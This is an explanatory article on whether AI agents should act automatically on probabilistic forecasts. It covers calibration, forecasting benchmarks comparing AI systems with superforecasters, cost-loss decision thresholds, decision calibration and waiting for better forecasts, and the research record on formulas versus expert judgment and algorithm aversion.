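# Should AI agents act automatically on probabilistic forecasts in high-stakes decisions?

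## What does it mean to act automatically on a forecast?

A forecast assigns a probability to something not yet known, such as a 30% chance that a river floods tomorrow, or to each of a range of possible outcomes. Action on a forecast is automatic when a fixed rule or an AI agent determines it and no person approves the particular case. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can carry out steps such as placing orders or operating equipment. If a rule opens a dam gate whenever the flood probability passes 30%, the action is automatic even though people wrote the rule, because nobody reviews the particular case before the gate moves.

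### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the river floods on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of flooding. Calibration matters a great deal for automatic action, because acting on the forecast as given means choosing the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. If events given a 10% chance really happen 30% of the time, that choice can be badly wrong.

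The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and being certain and right every time gives 0.

Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 100, and three forecasters each give a probability every morning.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Floods that followed | Calibrated? | Brier score |
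|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% every day | 10 in 100 days | Yes | 0.090 |
| Discerning | 40% on 20 days, 2.5% on 80 days | 8 in the 20, 2 in the 80 | Yes | 0.068 |
| Overconfident | 90% on the same 20 days, 0% on the other 80 | 8 in the 20, 2 in the 80 | No | 0.118 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help in running a dam, because it gives the same probability every morning and the operator has no reason to treat one day differently from another. The overconfident forecaster separates risky days from safe ones exactly as well as the discerning one does, but it gets the worst score of the three. No flood came on twelve of the twenty days when it called a flood nearly certain, and two floods came on days when it put the probability at zero. An engineer who worked with this forecaster for a season might learn to discount its forecasts, but a fixed rule would keep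 opening the gate until somebody corrected it.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of language models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. The leading models of the time, which are now old, were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than the base rate. Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can also be poorly calibrated in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd and market forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

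### Four ways to connect a forecast to a gate

Suppose a dam stands above a town. Opening its gate early makes room in the reservoir for flood water, but it wastes stored water and sends a surge down a river where people fish and graze cattle. A forecasting system estimates a 30% chance of a flood in the next 24 hours. That is just over this dam's decision threshold, the probability above which opening the gate is better in expectation than leaving it shut.

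The forecast may simply inform the duty engineer, who reads "30%", checks the rain gauges, perhaps phones someone upstream, and decides what to do. Or the software may use the forecast to set a default, such as "open by half" in tonight's gate plan, which the engineer can change before signing. Under a veto arrangement, the system announces that the gate will open in thirty minutes, and it opens unless the engineer stops it. Finally, the system may act alone, and the engineer learns of the opening from the log.

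Every version has the same forecast and the same gate, but they differ in what happens if the engineer has fallen asleep. If the forecast only informs the engineer or sets a default, the gate stays shut, and a flood would put the town under water. If the engineer has a veto or no role at all, the gate opens. A veto is therefore already a form of automatic action, but one that keeps a human check, meaning a step at which a person can delay, question or stop what is about to happen. The categories also blur in practice, because an engineer who signs every night's plan without reading it leaves the dam running almost automatically, even if the manual requires approval.

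A decision is high-stakes when a mistake could cause a large loss, couldn't be reversed, or would harm people who never agreed to bear the risk. The dam meets all three conditions whether the gate is opened or not, because leaving it shut can also harm people. A shop that orders umbrellas because of a rain forecast faces much lower stakes. If the forecast is wrong, the shop can sell the extra umbrellas next month, and any loss falls on the business that chose to trust the forecast. The shop can rely on its average results over many orders, but a town can't do the same if the first bad decision could destroy it.

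### How good AI forecasts have become

The most commonly cited comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares models with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Epoch AI, the test draws "dataset" questions automatically from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions from prediction platforms. All the questions are about outcomes nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

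In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entry was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in overall accuracy (p = 0.41, which means that if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time). That entry, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

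The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that comparing them with current AI forecasts on other questions requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The human data are also limited. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

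Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these people worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to what the benchmark measured is fair. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey respondent's worry that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but as of early December no results appear to be public.

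A more awkward criticism is that most entries would have done better on the market questions by copying the market's price. Each question comes with that price, recorded ten days before the forecast is due, and entrants see it when they answer. Dominus calculated the score for submitting the price unchanged and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse. After correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price on an uncorrected test, which is reasonable to use for them because other people had singled them out beforehand.

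Seeing the price helps a weak forecaster a lot. ForecastBench runs some simple models of its own with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Returning the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Copying would produce a correlation like that, but as Dominus notes, resemblance to a price does not establish how a system reached its answer, and the superforecasters had the prices as well.

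This matters for automatic action because a system that forecasts well by relying on market prices may do much worse at a dam, where no market trades on tomorrow's inflow to the reservoir. The dam's operator could not tell this from the system's ForecastBench score. About half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so much of the test covers questions that traders consider nearly settled.

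FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids comparing bots with outdated human forecasts and prevents them from copying the humans they compete against. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions at the same time, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals beat the bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. They scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins.

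The gap was even smaller in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with p = 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. But the bot team that nearly tied with them was hand-picked. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. An agent that uses whatever forecaster is available is therefore not getting the hand-picked team's accuracy.

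Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The best systems do seem to equal them on short-range, precisely worded questions about public events, and results from ForecastBench and FutureEval both support this, even though the two tests have different weaknesses. Neither test has yet shown that AI forecasters beat the best humans, and neither was designed to measure performance on rare, extreme events, where there is reason to expect these systems to do worse.

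### What a top score is worth

Matching the best human forecasters is a lower bar than it may seem, because even they are very far from knowing the future. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the superforecasters' overall ForecastBench score as 68.9 and that of the best specialised AI systems as 68.8. An ordinary human forecast averages 62.8, and an infallible oracle would score 100. Harford illustrates the superforecasters' score by imagining a forecaster who gives each event on one list a 68.9% chance and each event on another a 31.1% chance. If everything on the first list happened and nothing on the second did, that forecaster would score 68.9, which is far better than guesswork.

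The scale subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. The base-rate forecaster in the table above gets 70 by this formula, more than the superforecasters, only because floods are rare on that river. This is why ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of its questions.

Harford's imaginary forecaster is also badly calibrated, since events given 68.9% happened every time. A well-calibrated forecaster who answers either 89% or 11% to every question would score almost the same, 68.7, before any adjustment for difficulty. But an agent that requires 80% confidence before acting would treat the two very differently. It would ignore all of the first forecaster's warnings, even though they all came true. It would act on every 89% from the second and be wrong about one time in nine. A leaderboard would rank the two forecasters side by side, so a high rank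 is not enough to justify letting a rule use a forecaster's probabilities without adjustment.

### Why the question is new

Simple statistical systems have acted on their own scores for years, as when a bank's software declines a suspicious card payment. Forecasts of one-off events were harder to act on automatically, because good ones were scarce and slow to produce. Alexander recalls that hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, and that prediction markets covered only a small selection of questions of general interest.

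*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a trial of a forecasting system that the company FutureSearch provided to Alexander in the summer of 2026. The system estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The forecast came with 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement does not make them right, and nobody can check before 2040. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, puts the research time at half an hour for a machine and a week for a forecaster. De Neufville thinks the open question is now how much human supervision these systems still need.

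When forecasts took weeks to produce, they arrived as documents that someone had to read before deciding what to do. With forecasts that take five minutes and cost $8, a dam operator could buy one every hour for under $200 a day, and an agent could use each one to set the gate directly. Institutions usually relied on a person for this step because they had no other way to turn a forecast into an action, and most had never needed to find out whether that person made the decisions better or worse.

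## When is it right to act as if a forecast were true?

Suppose storms sometimes flood a chemical plant on the coast. Shutting the plant down for a day costs $1 million in lost production. A flood while the plant is running causes $50 million in damage, and shutting down in time prevents all of it. Every morning a forecasting system gives the probability of a flood that day, and a person or a program decides whether to keep the plant running.

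### The threshold rule

Shutting down costs C whatever the weather. Running costs nothing on a dry day and L on a flood day, where L is the loss that shutting down would have prevented. If the probability of a flood is p, running therefore costs p × L on average. Shutting down is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold, t, and for this plant it is 1/50, or 2%. If the forecast is 3%, running costs $1.5 million on average, so the plant should shut down. If it is 1%, running costs $500,000, so the plant should stay open.

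Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), which introduces a Google DeepMind weather model, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977), and notes that the ratio C/L alone is enough to describe a user's problem. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the same rule for an organiser who may have to cancel an outdoor event.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, describe medicine's version, the "therapeutic threshold", which is the lowest risk at which treating a patient is worthwhile. A threshold of 5% means that the benefit of treating someone who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. At the plant, the ratio is 49 to 1. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies a similar threshold to AI agents that must choose between acting and asking a person.

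A low threshold leads to many actions that look mistaken afterwards. If the plant shuts whenever the forecast is 3%, and the forecasts are well calibrated, the predicted event will not happen on about 97 of every 100 days it shuts.

### When a wrong probability costs money

Suppose floods follow a given forecast with frequency q, which may differ from the stated probability p. If p and q are on the same side of the threshold, the plant takes the same action it would have taken if the forecast had been q, so the error adds no cost. If they are on opposite sides, the plant takes the worse action, and the average extra cost is the difference between q × L and C. Since C = t × L, this difference is L × |q − t|.

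| Stated probability | True frequency | What the plant does | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Runs, should shut | $500,000 |
| 3% | 1% | Shuts, should run | $500,000 |
| 3% | 30% | Shuts, correctly | None |
| 1.9% | 2.1% | Runs, should shut | $50,000 |
| 1% | 30% | Runs, should shut | $14 million |

A forecast error of two percentage points can cost half a million dollars, even where an error of 27 points would cost nothing. When the threshold for shutting down is low, underestimating the risk is the more serious error, because a needless shutdown wastes at most $1 million, while running when a flood is certain costs $49 million more than shutting down.

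*Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of possible actions, using failed software tests at Mozilla as an example. A failure is either a real fault or a random glitch. Dismissing a real fault loses two hours of a developer's time, undoing a change that was fine loses one hour, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. Once rerunning the test is no longer worthwhile, the action that loses the least time on average is to dismiss the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 12.5%, undo the change if it is above 75%, and ask a person if it is in between. An estimate of 30% that should have been 50% therefore leads to the same action.

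Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what errors will cost, as *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) also notes. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 3% costs the plant $500,000 each time, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, which would hardly change a forecaster's position on a leaderboard.

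The same forecasts can also help one user and harm another. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) compares the cost of acting on a forecast with the cost of acting on historical frequencies. The score depends on the user's threshold, and a negative score means the user would do better with the historical frequencies.

### What full calibration guarantees

If forecasts are fully calibrated, p always equals q and no error crosses the threshold. Acting on the forecast as given then does at least as well as any other rule that uses only the forecast. Such a rule can't distinguish between mornings when the forecast is 3%. Floods come on 3% of those mornings, so shutting down has the lowest average cost across them, and the same argument works for every other stated probability. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) give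 the formal statement. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds the converse, that if forecasts are not calibrated, there is some decision for which a person who relied on them would have done better by consistently acting differently.

The words "uses only the forecast" matter because an engineer who can see waves already breaking over the wall has information that the forecast may lack, and could beat the rule even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. This is the best theoretical argument for a human check, but it holds only if the person has extra information and weighs it sensibly.

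A forecast that repeats the base rate every morning at the dam can be calibrated and still be useless. Even an informative forecast is worth more to some users than to others. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that a forecast's economic value always peaks for users whose threshold, the probability at which they act, equals the base rate. Without a forecast, those users have no reason to prefer either action, so almost any real information helps them.

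### Why a weaker guarantee can be enough

Full calibration is hard to achieve when a forecast covers many outcomes. Suppose the system gives a probability each morning for each of ten flood heights. It will rarely give the same ten numbers twice, so nobody can collect enough matching mornings to check whether those numbers are calibrated. The amount of data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

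*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) examines how a cautious decision-maker should use forecasts that have passed only some calibration tests. Each test gives a weight to every possible forecast and checks whether the weighted forecast errors average to zero. Full calibration means passing every such test.

Passing tests never fully establishes how accurate a forecaster's probabilities are. Kiyani and colleagues consider every "reality" consistent with the test results, where a reality specifies how often floods follow each possible forecast. One of these is always the reality in which every stated probability is exactly right. In others, some probabilities are wrong, but the errors cancel out in the tests.

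The cautious decision-maker considers every reality consistent with the tests the forecaster has passed, and chooses the decision rule with the best average result in its worst case. This is called a minimax rule. If the forecaster has passed no tests, anything could be true, so the decision-maker ignores the forecast and prepares for the worst. Only one reality is left once the forecaster has passed every test, and the decision-maker then acts on the forecast as given.

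Kiyani and colleagues prove that the shift between these extremes is sudden rather than gradual as the forecaster passes more tests. Acting on the forecast as given becomes minimax optimal as soon as the forecaster is decision calibrated, which takes only one test for each available action. For the plant, that means two tests. The average stated probability must match how often floods came across all the mornings when the forecast is above 2%, and separately across all the mornings when it is below 2%.

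When the plant acts on the forecasts as given, its average cost depends only on how many days it shuts and how many floods come on the days it runs. The tests fix both numbers, so this rule has the same average cost in every reality consistent with the tests. In one of those realities, the stated probabilities are exactly right, and no other rule has a lower average cost there. Every other rule must therefore have a worst case that is at least as bad.

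The guarantee is real but easy to overstate. Suppose the plant runs on 800 mornings, 200 with a forecast of 0.5% and 600 with a forecast of 1.5%. The forecasts imply ten floods, and ten come, so the system passes the test. But all ten might have come on the 0.5% mornings, making the true flood rate on those mornings 5%. In that case the plant should have shut on those 200 mornings, spending $200 million to avoid $500 million of damage. If the forecasts were right, shutting on those mornings would have cost $200 million to avoid one $50 million flood. An operator who can't tell which is true minimizes the worst-case loss by running on all 800 mornings. Someone who studied the individual forecasts might still find a better rule.

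A single forecaster can pass the tests for many users at once, but each test applies only to a particular set of costs. If the damage from a flood rose to $100 million, the plant's threshold would fall to 1%. The plant would then shut on mornings with a 1.5% forecast, and the old tests would no longer cover the decision. If the forecaster misses each of the two tests by up to 0.1 percentage points, averaged over all mornings, then by Kiyani and colleagues' bound the worst-case average cost of acting on the forecasts as given is at most $100,000 a day above the best achievable.

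*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) extends the result to controllers that repeatedly plan ahead from a forecast, which is closer to how software would run a dam or a power grid. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) argues for a similar standard in meteorology, where a forecast would count as calibrated if it correctly predicts the loss from each action.

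### What to do when a forecaster fails the tests

Forecasters often sort past forecasts into bins, such as 0–5% and 5–10%, and correct each bin so that its average matches what happened. If this is the forecasts' only guarantee, the minimax rule treats every forecast in a bin as if it were the bin's average. If the plant's lowest bin runs from 0 to 5% and averages 1%, a forecast of 4% counts as 1%, and the plant keeps running even though the forecast is above its 2% threshold. This is a good reason to put a bin's edge at the threshold. If there is only one bin, the rule uses the overall average, whatever the forecast.

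Ordinary training provides some guarantees about a model's forecasts. When a model with a linear final layer has been fully trained to minimise squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. This is much weaker than decision calibration, but it rules out enough possibilities for a cautious decision rule to do better than ignoring the forecast.

Kiyani and colleagues tested such a rule on two real datasets, with a small neural network as the forecaster. One decision was whether to provide 80%, 100% or 120% of a bike-sharing scheme's usual capacity, given a forecast of demand. The other was how much to invest in Californian housing. They scored both rules (higher is better) under ordinary conditions, and then under the conditions most harmful to acting on the forecast as given, which they created by changing the outcomes as much as the guarantee allowed.

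| Data | Conditions | Acting on the forecast as given | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing | Worst case | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule scored about 2% lower on the bike data and 4% lower on the housing data under ordinary conditions, but about 5% and 7% higher in the worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who cared only about the average score would need to think the worst case at least 37% likely for bikes, or 45% for housing, before choosing the cautious rule. The experiment did not measure how often worst-case conditions occur, and neither problem involved a loss on the scale of a flooded chemical plant.

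### Calibrated on average, wrong in this case

All these guarantees are about averages over a population of cases, so a forecaster can meet them and still be badly wrong about the group or year that matters.

Rothblum and Yona used records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months, to build a model that predicts death. The model was well calibrated overall but much worse calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen before or at admission. For this group, at some thresholds, following the model was worse than ignoring it and making the same choice for everyone.

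The same thing can happen over time. Suppose the forecast at the plant is always 1%, and the true rate is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth. The forecasts are calibrated because the long-run average is 1%, and the plant never shuts. In the bad year that mistake costs an average of $1.75 million a day. Doing better requires recognising a bad year early, which neither an automatic rule nor a human reviewer can do from the stated probability alone.

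### When nobody is sure of the costs

The right threshold depends on accurate figures for C and L. If the damage from a flood might be anywhere from $20 million to $100 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 1%. At a forecast of 3%, two managers who agree on the chance of a flood could reasonably disagree about whether to shut the plant. The plant's owner might also count only damage to the plant and leave out the harm to neighbours from breathing anything that leaked. An agent using the owner's figure for L would then consistently apply too high a threshold.

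Costs can also depend on how people respond. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* extends the cost-loss model to warnings that only some people obey. If everyone's chance of obeying is fixed, the best threshold for issuing a warning is still C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. But if false alarms make people less likely to obey the next warning, each warning has a further cost that C doesn't include. The derivation of C/L also assumes that acting doesn't change the probability being forecast, which is false in many markets and conflicts.

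### Waiting for a better forecast

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting. Often an agent can also wait for the next forecast and then decide.

Suppose the forecast probability of a flood tomorrow night is 3%. Shutting down today costs $1 million. A better forecast will be available tomorrow morning, but an emergency shutdown will then cost $1.5 million. Past experience suggests that the new forecast will be 12% with probability 0.2 and 0.75% with probability 0.8, which averages to today's 3%. Tomorrow's threshold for shutting down will be 1.5/50, or 3%. If the forecast rises to 12%, the plant will shut down at a cost of $1.5 million. If it falls to 0.75%, the plant will keep running, at an average cost of $375,000. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × $1.5 million plus 0.8 × $375,000, or $600,000.

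Waiting therefore saves $400,000 compared with shutting the plant today, even though today's forecast is above today's threshold. An agent that shut the plant as soon as the probability passed 2% would waste money even if its forecast were perfectly calibrated. Waiting is better as long as tomorrow's shutdown costs less than $3.5 million.

This saving exists because a shutdown is partly irreversible: the plant can't recover the $1 million if tomorrow's forecast turns out to be good. But waiting can be irreversible too, so it isn't enough to tell an agent to be careful with irreversible actions. If there were also a 1% chance that the sea came over the wall tonight, the average cost of waiting would rise to about $1.1 million, and the plant should shut down at once.

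Jewson and colleagues work out the general rule. On Thursday, the organiser of a Saturday event needs to know the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and the chance of bad weather on Saturday if that forecast is not bad enough. They tested the rule on 30 summers of real temperature forecasts for Stockholm. It did better overall than three simpler strategies, although in some settings it did worse than applying the ordinary threshold each day.

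Most forecasting systems don't supply these extra numbers. A delay, whether a person or a timer imposes it, is worth its drawbacks only if a forecast of 3% will soon become much clearer, not if it will still be 3% tomorrow.

### How much risk to accept

The threshold rule minimises average cost, which suits an umbrella shop better than a town below a dam. The town may reasonably pay more on average to make ruin less likely.

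In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) measures how far the aim of minimizing average loss can diverge from that of limiting extreme losses. In an example with a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and a threshold of 10%, a warning system minimizes average loss when it gives false alarms on 8% of safe days, but minimizes very large monthly losses when it gives them on 23%. Stephenson's formulas imply that moving from 8% to 23% raises the share of events caught from about 47% to 75%, but also raises the average monthly loss from 0.81 to 0.99, compared with 1.00 for never acting. Protecting against the worst months therefore gives up nearly all of the forecasts' average savings. The two aims diverge further as events become rarer.

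*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines which attitude to risk an AI agent should have. It compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would treat them as equally good. In one set of experiments cited in the report, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition.

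One option is to treat the agent as the user's representative, which should copy the user's attitude to risk. Another is to treat it as a tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or limits to get good results. The case for copying the user's attitude is stronger if people care about the risks taken on their behalf as well as the outcomes. For example, someone whose adviser secretly gambled their pension and won might still feel wronged.

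Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that anyone deciding for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, should be as risk-averse as is reasonable. At the plant, this would mean a threshold below 2%, because a disaster can happen only if the plant keeps running. This rule is less helpful at a dam where either opening the gate or keeping it shut can kill people.

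The threshold rule can account for some kinds of risk aversion. If the town counts a $50 million loss as if it were $100 million, the threshold falls to 1% and the mathematics is otherwise unchanged. But Kiyani and colleagues' proof requires the value of each action to be a linear function of the probabilities, so it doesn't cover a decision-maker who objects to variability itself. They leave that case open. Changing the threshold also doesn't help if an agent states a probability and then ignores it when acting.

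### Why high stakes make forecasts harder to check

Since t is C/L, the threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If a flood at the plant could cause $1 billion of damage and shutting it down still cost $1 million, the threshold would be 0.1%. The decision would then depend on whether the chance of a flood was, say, 0.05% or 0.2%, which is very hard to learn from experience.

Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes a lot of data, yet for a plant with a threshold of 1.5%, that difference determines whether it should act. Suppose the system has forecast a 1% chance of flooding on each of 100 mornings. If the true rate is 2%, there is still about a 13% chance that no flood occurred. If it is 1%, there is about a 26% chance of two or more floods. The results from 100 mornings therefore do little to show which rate is correct.

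Over 800 mornings with a 1% flood forecast, an operator should expect about 8 floods if the forecasts are right and 16 if the true rate is 2%. If the operator rejects the forecasts after 13 or more floods, they would detect a true rate of 2% about 80% of the time and wrongly reject accurate forecasts about 6% of the time. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes around 1,550 mornings. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many mornings at either level of accuracy.

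These counts also assume that the cases are independent, but days within the same storm are not. The 99 questions in the spring round of FutureEval would have been far too few even if all of them had been 1% questions. Decision calibration needs only one test per action, but it has the same problem, because the test for the days when the plant runs still has to measure a frequency of around 1%.

An operator who can't verify the forecasts may still be able to put a limit on their error. Rothblum and Yona work out which threshold then minimises the worst-case regret, meaning how much worse the chosen threshold does than the best one in hindsight. Suppose the forecast is 1.5% and could be wrong by up to three percentage points. The true frequency can't be below zero, so it lies between 0 and 4.5%. On average, running could cost up to $1.25 million more than shutting, while shutting could cost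 at most $1 million more than running. The plant should therefore shut, even though the forecast is below the 2% threshold.

If the possible error e is between t and 2t, where t is the original threshold, the adjusted threshold is 2t − e. With an error of up to three percentage points, the plant's threshold falls from 2% to 1%. With an error of four points or more, it falls to zero, and the plant should shut every day whatever the forecast.

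A threshold based on the largest error in any group of forecasts can be far too cautious. Rothblum and Yona found that it often made decisions worse on the brain-injury data. A threshold based on the average error worked better and effectively removed the harm to patients who had lacked oxygen. But the average error at a threshold of 0.1% is just as hard to measure. A plant with a threshold that low can't rely on its forecasts to choose the safe days, and it may do better with protection cheap enough to leave in place all year, such as a higher sea wall.

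## Why have people refused to act on forecasts, and were they wrong?

A threshold rule helps only if people will use it, and for most of a century people with access to good forecasts have often preferred their own judgment. In 1928, the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts regarded as favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners' chances. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

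Grove and Meehl believe this was the earliest test of a formula against expert judgment (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). In "clinical" prediction, a person considers the facts and reaches a conclusion. In "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed procedure combines the facts and always gives the same answer for the same case. Grove and Meehl complain that most professionals still relied on clinical judgment after 66 years of results favouring formulas.

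### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the pattern widely known with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 comparisons of formulas with experts. The formulas did at least as well in all of them, including one study that Meehl had counted as a win for the experts but that turned out to contain a statistical error.

An early study helps to explain the advantage. In 1941, Wittman compared a scale with the judgment of psychiatric staff in predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 ratings from each patient's history and examination, using weights that Wittman chose by judgment. Some ratings were highly speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale put about 81% of the patients in the right one of five outcome categories,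 while the staff got about 45% right. Since many of the ratings were psychiatrists' own impressions, the scale's advantage seems to have come from combining them more consistently.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl describe the same 136 studies, which cover medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so they did not identify a field where experts were reliably better.

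In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, but the extra information gave them no advantage on average. Years of experience also made little difference.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) why formulas can predict better than people. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, but a person's conclusion can change with tiredness, a recent memorable case or the order of the facts. People also seldom learn how their predictions turned out, so it is hard for them to find out which facts deserve weight.

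The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, turn the finding into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, a statistical rule will predict social outcomes at least as reliably as an expert, and usually more reliably. Their examples include a formula that accounted for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux and outperformed expert tasters. They quote a description of the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

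The record is impressive, but it mostly concerns outcomes with plenty of past cases, rather than rare disasters. Predicting outcomes in these studies also differs from checking a system's decisions. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which experts could reserve judgment on hard cases while the formula had to predict every one, because that would have been unfair to the formula. But a duty engineer who stops one gate opening in a hundred is reserving judgment on the other ninety-nine. An expert who predicts worse than a formula across all cases could still be worth listening to when they occasionally object.

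### Losing faith after a mistake

People may refuse to use formulas they know predict better because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this explanation in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). The term means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that is at least as accurate.

In three of the five studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They saw eight facts about a real past applicant, including test scores and work experience, and predicted how that person had ranked among their classmates on a scale of 0 to 100. In the other two, participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of information.

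| Study | Task | Participants | Average error of the model | Average error of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Business students | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | Business students | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

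In Study 1, for example, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw how the model did on 15 applicants, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten applicants would depend entirely on their own forecasts or entirely on the model's, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

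In all four studies that compared the groups, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put people off their own forecasts. The size of the effect varied a lot. The reported test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was lower among people who had seen both forecasters than among those who had not seen the model, by at most about 41 percentage points in Study 1 and 24 in Study 4, but only about 13 and 16 in the airline studies, where the model had its biggest advantage.

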